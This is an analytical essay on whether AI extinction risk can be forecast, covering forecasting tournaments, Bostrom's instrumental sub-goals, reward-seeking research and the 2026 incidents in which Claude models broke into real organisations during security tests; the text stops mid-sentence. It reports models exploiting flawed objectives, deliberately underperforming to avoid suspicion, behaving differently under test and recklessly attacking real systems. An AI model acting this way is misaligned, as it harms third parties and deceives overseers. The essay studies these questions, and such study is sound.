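Probabilities for events without precedent have to rest on judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked participants for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and counted a population below 5,000 as extinction.

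| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' upper-quartile forecast is at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower-quartile forecast. Even among the experts, the upper quartile is 48 times the lower one. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, since nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI also overestimated how worried the others were.

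Narayanan and Kapoor found speculation instead of quantitative models in the reasons participants gave. In one scenario, an AI cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and wipes out humanity by accident. The estimates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a related survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million when the organisers asked for odds and gave different examples.

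Some of the disagreement was about whether AGI would arrive. In a follow-up survey, participants gave estimates on the assumption that AGI would exist by 2070, meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy as much. The superforecasters' median estimate rose from 0.225 to 1 percent and the experts' from 2 to 6 percent. The gap shrank only from about ninefold to sixfold, which suggests that the two groups disagreed mostly about how dangerous AGI would be. Only 23 experts answered, so the exact ratio is unreliable.

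### Track records on rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at one kind of forecast may not carry over to another, so an official may not be able to rely on whoever has the best record. Someone who predicts elections brilliantly, for example, has no special authority on alien landings. Some leading forecasting researchers partly agree. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain that superforecasting was meant to help intelligence analysts, which required questions with quick answers, and was never meant to assess extreme risks. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback is slow and good proxies are hard to find.

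The 2022 tournament tried to avoid the long wait for outcomes by rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts. This method, called reciprocal scoring, has worked as well as ordinary scoring for questions such as the effects of Covid policies. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that future participants can now easily copy the published medians.

They also argue that a good overall record can hide a habit of exaggerating rare risks. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.1 percent, another exaggerates it to 1 percent, and it doesn't happen. The two forecasters get almost the same score under two common scoring methods. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and worse ones score below it. Their log scores differ by only 0.009. The Brier score is the square of the difference between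 the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, and lower is better. Their Brier scores differ by about 0.0001.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1 percent, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they estimate that each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95 percent chance of the better log score, and about a trillion for the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect G's overestimates in practice.

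These figures assume that F and G answer different questions. F might then score worse just because more of F's questions had surprising outcomes, and such luck averages out only over an enormous number of forecasts. In a tournament, though, forecasters can answer the same questions. F and G would give identical forecasts on the 99 percent of questions where the true probability is above 1 percent, so luck on those would cancel exactly. Narayanan and Kapoor do not work out this case, and the derivation below is new.

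Let ε be the lowest probability G will give (here 0.01) and p the true probability of an event. The forecasts differ only when p is below ε. If the event then happens, F's log score minus G's is ln(p/ε), which is negative. If it doesn't happen, the difference is about ε − p in F's favour. Weighting these by how likely they are, and averaging over all questions, gives F an average lead per question of

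∫₀^ε [p ln(p/ε) + (ε − p)] dp = ε²/4.

The variance of the lead on a single question also comes to about ε²/4, so the standard deviation is ε/2. Over N questions, F's expected lead is Nε²/4, with a standard deviation of √N × ε/2. F has a 95 percent chance of being ahead when the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations, which requires

N ≈ (2 × 1.645/ε)² ≈ 11/ε².

For ε = 0.01, that is about 108,000 questions. The figure of 1.645 assumes a bell curve, and allowing for the lopsided distribution of the lead raises the total to about 140,000. With the Brier score, the average lead is ε³/3 and the variance is about ε⁴/3, so the number of questions needed is between 8/ε² and 10/ε². Under either score, F needs roughly 10/ε² questions, or about 100,000. Narayanan and Kapoor's own figures leave out constant factors. With those factors included, they would be about 2 billion and 2 trillion.

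A hundred thousand questions is still far too many for any real tournament, and the one in 2022 had only 172. But only about 1,000 of them concern events with a true probability below 1 percent. About five of those events will happen, whereas G's forecasts imply that ten will. An organiser who asked only about such unlikely events could therefore detect G's error with about 1,000 questions.

Larger exaggerations can be detected with fewer events. If G gives 1 percent to 300 independent events that each have a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none will happen. If G's figure were right, the chance of none happening would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong that the exaggeration is undetectable. The harder problem is to find several hundred events that resemble an AI catastrophe and whose outcomes are already known. That is the reference-class problem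 again, and their argument there is much stronger.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The log score adds an incentive to estimate high, because a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that happens receives an infinite penalty. They infer that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of the range.

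Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. The forecaster can expect the best log score by reporting the average, about 0.34 percent, which is 34 times the middle value. The average is also the correct overall probability of the event given the forecaster's beliefs, and it is the one to use in a decision, although Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the middle value may better match what people mean by a true belief.

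If officials do use these probabilities, Narayanan and Kapoor would have them give more weight to superforecasters than to AI experts. Results from the tournament's resolved questions provide little support for this, since superforecasters were no more accurate than experts overall and were less accurate on AI. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each kind of expertise.

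### The case for stating a number

Molly Hickman, who worked on the tournament and later at the forecasting site Metaculus, has defended giving probabilities for events without precedent, partly because words convey likelihood less clearly than numbers. When a researcher asked 23 NATO officers what phrases about likelihood meant to them, their answers varied widely. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that people misread numbers too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15 percent, about a thousand times what Narayanan and Kapoor would consider optimistic. But they could see this disagreement only because Khan had given a number.

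Numbers also let people check whether their beliefs are consistent. Hickman imagines someone who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1 percent chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the existential risk estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of reaching one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the stated risk. Hickman does not mention this, but it helps the case for numbers, since the mistake could not have been found if the person had only said "very unlikely".

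Repeated forecasts can also show how opinion changes as evidence comes in. On Metaculus, the combined probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent on February 11, 2022. Some commentators were still ruling out an invasion that week, and it began on February 24. This is a good argument for giving probabilities to one-off events. But because countries have invaded their neighbours many times, it is much weaker support for giving a probability of human extinction, which has no precedent.

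Another objection is that uncertainty also undermines confidence that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know whether a restriction would raise or lower it. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they set out the downsides of such measures and propose ways to make society more resilient. The history of regulation provides evidence about the downsides of restrictions, but very little about their effect on the chance of extinction.

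Officials who decline to give a probability still imply one when they make a decision. Suppose a safeguard would cost $1 billion a year and halve the yearly chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The safeguard is worth the money if that chance is above 0.02 percent, because half of 0.02 percent of $10 trillion is $1 billion. An official who accepts these figures but rejects the safeguard as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower than that. This implied probability is only an upper limit, and it rises if the official doubts that the safeguard would work. An official may therefore only need to decide whether the risk is above or below 0.02 percent, which is easier than choosing between 0.38 and 3 percent.

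### Reasons the public can accept

Narayanan and Kapoor answer with a principle from political philosophy, that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing open models, whose parameters anyone can download, would harm the people and companies that use them. The government would owe them a better explanation than that forecasters put the risk at 3 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore place the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. They accept that forecasts may help private companies, which do not owe the public such an explanation.

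This is a reasonable reply to the point about implied numbers. An official can reject a restriction because nobody has justified it, without believing the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite Friedman and Zeckhauser, who argue that two identical probabilities can deserve different responses if one has better evidence behind it or reasonable people disagree less about it.

But the principle doesn't apply to every guardrail. Paying for research or for tests of new models hardly limits anyone's freedom, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible. The public may also accept reasons that don't depend on a probability of extinction, such as a documented break-in by an AI agent. How much proof to demand depends partly on whether a missed disaster or a false alarm would be worse. Superforecasting aims to catch real events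 with few false alarms, while the risk theorist Nassim Taleb would accept many false alarms to be warned of a systemic disaster. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers consider the two approaches complementary. A government could sensibly apply Taleb's standard to cheap precautions and require stronger evidence for bans.

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for capability milestones, such as when AI will reach a given score or have a given economic effect. These events are neither unique nor rare, so a good record of predicting them is evidence of skill. But they warn that forecasters often make a milestone measurable by making it trivial. More than 1,300 people on Metaculus gave a combined probability of 96 percent that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast, but only because the question defined intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics,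 physics and computer science. They would prefer forecasts of how AI changes people's work or military spending.

This exception matters for the argument that general-purpose AI is too distant to analyse, because the distance claim is itself a forecast about capabilities. The case against extinction probabilities therefore gives no reason to leave it untested. A forecast that agents will not run a business unaided before 2035 can be scored, as long as it defines "unaided". Hickman reaches a similar position from the other side, and thinks that much of the value for policymakers lies in identifying the observable events that would come before a catastrophe.

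### Shared standards and the effect of forecasts

Sarma and colleagues suggest that the field may be in what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state, in which researchers have no shared standards for what counts as evidence or which questions to ask. Better scoring of forecasts would not solve this. For example, more test results may not settle a disagreement about what GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 means. Sarma and colleagues still think forecasting is useful because it forces people to state the assumptions that divide them, though this is a more modest use than supplying a number for a cost-benefit calculation.

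Forecasts can also change what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about how fast the number of components on a chip was growing. The semiconductor industry then planned around it, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because companies knew they would fall behind if they did not keep up. Predictions that AGI is near may similarly bring it nearer by attracting money and staff, while predictions that it is far away may encourage complacency. Forecasters and people at AI companies also share social circles, so their errors may not be independent.

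A warning can also prevent the event it predicts. If governments act on a forecast of 10 percent and no disaster follows, the forecast will look like a false alarm even if it was accurate when made. Asteroid forecasters can avoid this problem by estimating the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect the object. AI has no such baseline, because people build it, and companies make their products more controllable as a normal part of business. A single probability of catastrophe therefore combines an estimate of the technology's danger with a guess about how people will respond. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking conditional questions instead, such as how a forecast would change under a particular policy. An answer of "3 percent without the rule and 2 percent with it" would rest on no more precedent than a single figure of 3 percent, but it would at least bear on whether to adopt the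 rule.

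## What can be predicted about a system whose design is unknown

Officials who cannot put a probability on an AI catastrophe could still prepare for one if they knew how a dangerous system would behave. According to the character claim, they cannot know this either. A system's behaviour depends on its design, its training examples and rewards, and the tools, permissions and supervision it has in use. All of these are unknown for a general-purpose system that nobody has built. A scenario in which such a system deceives its makers, copies itself and takes over a power grid therefore describes an imaginary system, and a safeguard designed for it may not work on any real one.

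Adding detail makes a scenario more vivid but less likely. If a story has ten independent steps, each 80 percent likely, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 percent.

Research on existing systems also supports the claim. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied over 100 ways of training agents on one or more tasks in sequence, and tested the agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They write that researchers lack a principled understanding of how an agent's training history shapes its behaviour in new environments. OpenAI describes how LLMs trained in one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, may start behaving badly in unrelated settings, an effect known as emergent misalignment. If people who know a system's whole history can be surprised by its behaviour, someone writing decades before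 the system exists is much less able to predict it.

But the claim goes too far if it rules out every prediction. A novice playing a strong chess program can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly allow, in their comparison with the start of the Industrial Revolution, that it would have been useful even then to think about what an industrial world would look like. The disagreement is about which general predictions hold across many possible designs.

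### Speculative risks and the paperclip scenario

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute makes a more careful version of the claim. They define misalignment as an AI acting against the intent of its developer or user. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk", meaning that its true level may be zero and that further observation or research could settle whether it is. The asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk in this sense. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and better measurements resolved the question. Nuclear war does not fit the definition, because an analyst who puts the risk of it in the next decade at 10 percent is mostly expressing uncertainty about how events will unfold, which more observation is unlikely to remove.

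Their main example of speculation about AI is a well-known thought experiment about a system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The system infers that power would help, gains control of the world's resources, including those people need to survive, and turns them into paperclips.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no organisation would let such a system make important decisions until it had done well at less important ones. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run a factory.

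This is a good argument against a machine that lacks common sense. It is weaker against deceptive alignment, in which a system passes its tests and behaves well in early use but does harm once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can examine a model's internals, that better AI also makes deception easier to detect, and that institutions have other defences, such as financial controls. They may be right, but this is itself a fairly confident prediction about systems that do not exist yet.

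The AI Futures Project replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the line between speculative and other risks is incoherent. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war as well as AI. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16 to 40 percent, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. For both nuclear war and AI, unknown facts could be decisive, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan or whether future AI systems will behave like agents. The group adds that even if the distinction were coherent, it would not justify neglecting speculative risks. In early 2020, some people dismissed the risk of a Covid pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread outside China.

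The Covid example is only partly fair, since there had been many pandemics before. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more money for research on AI risks, so they are not proposing to ignore those risks. A risk described as speculative may still be large, and astronomers took a 2 percent chance seriously enough to keep measuring.

The asteroid comparison also fits AI badly because YR4's orbit already existed when astronomers measured it, whereas the danger from a future AI depends on designs that people have yet to choose. Research can show whether a particular kind of system is dangerous, and Narayanan and Kapoor sensibly limit their point to systems that people are building or envisioning. But a sceptic who thinks later systems will be nothing like today's cannot also expect today's research to settle whether those later systems are dangerous. For that sceptic, the risk from AI is closer to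 the risk of nuclear war, which also depends on choices that people have yet to make.

### Bostrom's three routes

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) made the best-known case that people can predict something about a superintelligent system before it exists. His orthogonality thesis seems to make this harder, because it holds that how intelligent a system is places almost no limit on what it ultimately wants, which could even be to count the grains of sand on an island. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, so a system could be extremely intelligent without having any human concerns. Even so, he saw three ways to make predictions about such a system.

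One way to predict what a system will try to do, without knowing its design, is to find out what its designers want. This assumes that they can build a system that reliably pursues the goal they choose, a degree of control that today's developers lack, as emergent misalignment shows. It also assumes that the goal will stay the same as the system changes, and that outsiders can learn what the designers want.

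A system's motives might also be predictable through inheritance. If engineers made a digital mind by copying a human brain in detail, it might keep the original person's motives, though Bostrom warned that the copying or later enhancement could easily corrupt them. Nobody has copied a human brain, so inheritance doesn't yet apply as he described it. LLMs learn a great deal from human writing, but imitating what millions of people wrote ties a system to human motives much more loosely than copying one person's brain would.

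The best-known way to predict such a system's behaviour is to identify sub-goals that are useful for almost any final goal. Bostrom named five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. An AI that only wanted to calculate the digits of pi would not value power for its own sake, but it could calculate more digits with more computers. Even a modest goal might not limit a system's use of resources. A system that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had made 32, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it cared about to do so.

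This prediction also assumes that the agent has goals that extend into the future, can see that a sub-goal would help, and would gain more than it loses by pursuing it. Bostrom himself noted that an agent with capable rivals, or with no easy way to turn raw materials into something useful, might gain little by expanding. An agent could also have a goal that its own survival would frustrate, so the prediction can't hold for every logically possible goal. But developers choose goals to get projects completed, and most projects go better with more time and resources.

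Bostrom claimed only that a superintelligent system's sub-goals were predictable. He did not think its behaviour would be easy to predict in detail, because it might find methods that no person would think of, even ones based on undiscovered physics. His view is compatible with much of the character claim.

### Thought experiments and trends

AI systems often acquire abilities that nobody designed, simply because they get bigger. In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022), Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, concluded that forecasters need more than one starting point to deal with this, not that they should give up on prediction. Trends in current systems are useful but miss new kinds of behaviour. Analogies with familiar cases, especially people, can suggest what is missing, but they can lead forecasters to assume that an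 AI will think like a person. Steinhardt therefore added thought experiments in which forecasters treat the AI as an ideal optimiser and work out what would get it the best score.

This approach assumes that a trained network resembles an ideal optimiser closely enough for conclusions about the optimiser to apply to the network. Steinhardt accepted that the approach leaves out most of what researchers know about real networks, and he meant it to supplement trends and analogies.

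It also assumes that people can learn about the world by imagining it, which philosophers dispute. John Norton, in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, argues that thought experiments are ordinary arguments in a vivid form, so they can be no better than their premises. This view helps in assessing the paperclip scenario, whose premises are that a system has one fixed goal, pursues it without limit, and gains enough power before anyone stops it. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly dispute the last premise. Someone who rejects the first can still learn from the scenario, because a system with several goals may also do harm in pursuit of one of them.

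### How older predictions turned out

Several predictions about advanced AI are older than LLMs, so the people who made them could not have fitted them to today's systems.

| Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|
| AI will exploit flaws in a stated objective | Borne out |
| AI will behave differently when it recognises a test | Borne out |
| AI will hide harmful aims until it is powerful | Undecided |
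| AI will seek resources and survival for almost any goal | Undecided |
| AI will misread instructions by taking them literally | Mostly wrong |
| Programmers will write an AI's goals in by hand | Wrong for LLMs |

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that a machine might pursue the purpose people had given it instead of the one they really wanted. Current systems often do this. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists examples such as writing code that only passes the known tests, training on the test questions and playing down problems. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes an experiment with four games, each containing a loophole that the models often learned to use without being told to. Later researchers who made similar predictions to Wiener's had some help from trends, though, because even before LLMs, a program trained on a boat-racing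 game had learned to circle the same targets for points without finishing the race.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom predicted that an AI might behave well while it was still weak and people were watching it. Models do now change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) quotes a model that decided to side with its users because it thought its graders would reward that. It also cites a case from Anthropic in which a model gained access to answers it was not supposed to see, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is concealment on a small scale, and nobody has caught a system waiting for a chance to take power. A system that hid its aims well would leave little evidence, so this part of the prediction remains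 undecided.

The evidence about resources is similarly limited. In one of the 2026 security incidents, a model looked for money and accounts that nobody had given it. It did so because it needed them to finish an exercise, which fits Bostrom's reasoning, but it did not look for any beyond what the exercise required.

AI that takes instructions too literally has mostly failed to appear. LLMs learn from human writing and usually work out what people mean, so a current chatbot asked for the quickest way to get paperclips will suggest a nearby shop rather than a robbery. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about this version of the danger. However, Bostrom also argued in 2014 that an AI might understand what its makers meant and be indifferent to it. That argument still stands, and in practice such indifference looks much like exploiting a flawed objective.

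Bostrom was also wrong, at least for LLMs, about how machines would get their goals. In 2012 he thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating pi, than one with human-like values. Game-playing programs do have simple goals. But nobody writes an LLM's goals by hand, and training on human text produces a model that at least acts on a wide range of human norms. It would be much harder to make an LLM whose only goal was to calculate pi. Reinforcement learning may partly reverse this. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis about what training produces, because it is a simple goal and requires no unnecessary reasoning about means and ends. If so, more training could produce the kind of simple goal Bostrom expected, without a programmer writing it.

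Six predictions picked with hindsight are too few and too selectively chosen to yield a success rate. But the two that clearly failed assumed a particular design, in which programmers would state a goal in a formal language and the machine would follow it literally. The prediction that AI would exploit flawed objectives assumes only that developers reward a result that is easier to measure than what they want, which they have done with several very different designs. The character claim is therefore strongest against predictions that assume a specific design.

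### Two readings of the 2026 incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. The models were supposed to find secret information in a simulated network. They had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it.

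LeCun told Forlini that such incidents result from badly built sandboxes, and that the agents did what people had asked. Some security specialists broadly agree. Ross McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, described OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in as mainly a failure of containment, and drew the same lesson from Anthropic's disclosure. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* adds that neither company's models would have broken in without prompting. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. None of the four prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack.

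Anthropic's first reading was similar to LeCun's. It called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the internet they could see was simulated. In September 2026, Anthropic revised this view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, where it also blamed two kinds of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, in which it keeps trying to finish a task even when this could do harm.

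The change came from experiments in which Anthropic restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, from points partway through the record and edited the evidence it saw. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model more often admitted that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model could evidently recognise the signs, but something about being in the middle of the task changed how it interpreted them.

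The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped by itself once it realised the systems were real, but it kept going in most of the reruns, so stopping may have been luck.

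These results can test LeCun's explanation. If leaky sandboxes were the whole cause, different models should act alike in the same sandbox. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The sandbox explains how the models reached the internet, but this difference must come from the models. A separate incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, involved no leak. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it still took a series of unauthorised actions.

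LeCun's claim that the agents did as people had asked is closer to the truth. Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercise, worked together or tried to hide what they did. But people had asked them to attack a simulation. Few employers would say that an employee who damaged a stranger's property while running an errand had done as asked, even though the employee was pursuing the assigned task.

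Anthropic is assessing its own products, and METR has begun an independent investigation. Anthropic also supports a coordinated slowdown in AI development, and alarming findings might encourage one. However, the September reading is less flattering to its models than the July one. The 30 percent figure is also uncertain, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

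The incidents are also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that bad systems will fail their early tests. The harm happened during the tests themselves, and Anthropic's checks before release had not detected misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real, though it had seen milder forms of both biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier models. Someone could have correctly predicted that an agent would one day do real damage in the narrow pursuit of a task, but not when or in what kind of test. Still, the newer models did better, which roughly fits the cycle of failure and redesign that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

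### Predicting traits from the training process

None of Bostrom's routes looks closely at training, which matters more now that developers grow an AI's goals instead of writing them. Researchers have begun to predict which traits training will favour. Reinforcement learning makes a model's better-scoring attempts at a task more likely in future. This resembles natural selection, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics to describe it. Let π be the share of attempts that show some behaviour, and L its log-odds, ln(π/(1 − π)). In the simplest version,

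dL/dt = κηg,

where g is the average reward advantage of the behaviour over the alternatives, in standard deviations, and κη is a constant for how fast the model learns.

Suppose training raises the log-odds of a rewarded behaviour at a constant rate. A behaviour that starts in 1 percent of attempts has log-odds of −4.6, and one that starts in one attempt in a million has log-odds of −13.8. A behaviour occurs in half of all attempts when its log-odds reach zero, so the rarer one needs only three times as much training to get there. A bad behaviour that is too rare for testers to notice could therefore become common fairly quickly if training happens to reward it.

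The developers of Beam fitted the constant on a single training run and used a related equation to predict how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, so they accounted for a little over 60 percent of the variation, which is impressive for such a simple model. But the method predicts what more training will do to an existing system, so it can't describe one that nobody has started to build.

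Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that. This earns rewards in every environment, unlike a trick that works in only one game. Similarly, in an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking outcompetes other strategies if training is varied enough, even if it starts out very rare.

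Højmark and colleagues tested directly for reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership preferred completing tasks. The researchers then gave both copies a task that neither could finish without breaking an explicit promise.

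Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40 percent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded task completion, and 24 percent if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. The effect of the model's beliefs about its grader therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

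This is what the theory predicts, but it may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the result with Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The o3 versions also had no safety training, which makes them unlike a product that people can use. So the character claim is right that details of training matter, but nobody can yet say exactly which ones produce the trait.

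All of this research assumes that later systems will learn in roughly the same way. *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) revisits a reason to study that case, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave in 2016. He argued that developers might reach AGI without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence, and that anyone who finds this plausible cannot dismiss safety research on the grounds that nobody knows the design of powerful AI. The argument doesn't require current methods to be the most likely path to AGI. Even a sceptic who gives them a one-in-four chance has some reason to care what they produce.

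If LeCun is right and general-purpose AI comes from a different design, some predictions would be more likely to hold than others. His proposed system would still choose the actions with the lowest predicted cost. If the cost leaves out something people care about, the system will tend to choose actions that exploit the omission, which is the problem Wiener described. It is much harder to predict whether such a system would reason about its graders, as the o3 versions did, because its developers might train it without any.

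## Whether safety work must wait for a design

Even if people can predict some of what a general-purpose system will do, they may be unable to make it safe until they have its design. Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun both argue this, each with a well-known analogy.

### Overpopulation on Mars and jets in 1925

Ng gave his analogy in 2015, when he was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he doesn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he doesn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Colonists on Mars might be dying of pollution in a few hundred years, he said, but nobody can do anything useful about that today. AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, Ng said, but "I don't know how to productively work on that". In a written version, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, he added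 that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom" when they should be dealing with problems such as lost jobs.

The analogy holds only if no useful work is possible yet, and a long wait does not establish that. The comparison with Mars also makes waiting look safer than it may be for AI. If a colony of 1,000 people grew by 3 percent a year, which is fast for a human population, it would take more than 460 years to reach a billion. The colonists would see the crowding coming and have centuries to respond. Ng does not show that people would have so much notice with AI, and in the written version he said that nobody could predict when the next breakthrough would come. He has since shortened his forecast from centuries to decades.

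In June 2023, LeCun compared asking how to make human-level AI safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe (Taylor 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). In May 2024, he replied to a researcher who was leaving OpenAI and had called for work on controlling AI much smarter than people (Slashdot, *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*). In his post, which Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun* reproduces, he argued that such work could not be urgent while nobody had even a rough idea of how to build something more intelligent than a cat. He compared it to calling in 1925 for urgent work on controlling aircraft that would carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at almost the speed of sound. Such aircraft did become safe, through decades of engineering and gradual refinement, and he expects the same of AI.

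This argument needs two premises. The first is that safety work depends on the details of a design, so little of value can be done before the design exists. The second is that developers can learn from failures afterwards, which is possible only if the early failures are small enough to survive.

LeCun's own remarks count against the first premise. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he said that nobody had a good design for a superintelligent system, but also that he had thought for years about how to make one safe. His idea was to build in objectives that the system could not violate while carrying out a task, which is safety research without a finished design. He also said in 2023 that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". This is sensible, but somebody has to work out how to recognise an unsafe system before anyone builds it.

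Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, replied to Ng in a 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He argued that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take. Russell also objected that no one is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are spending heavily to make AI more capable. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

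The asteroid analogy is a good answer to the claim that distance justifies waiting, but a weaker answer to the claim that there is nothing useful to do, because astronomers could measure an asteroid's path and engineers could start work at once. In a 2015 forum discussion, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI is "unfriendly AI"), one commenter who had looked into the subject thought Ng was right that there was no conventionally productive way to work on it.

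Russell's point about breathing is more helpful here. Engineers can develop an air supply without knowing which rocket will carry it, because they know how much oxygen a person needs. But they can't test the rocket's fuel valves until somebody has designed the rocket. Whether AI safety work should wait for a design depends on how much of it, like testing the valves, requires one.

### The lead-time calculation

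Suppose general-purpose AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving within 5 years and a 50 percent chance of arriving within 20, and the chance rises evenly in between. The chance that it has arrived by year t is then

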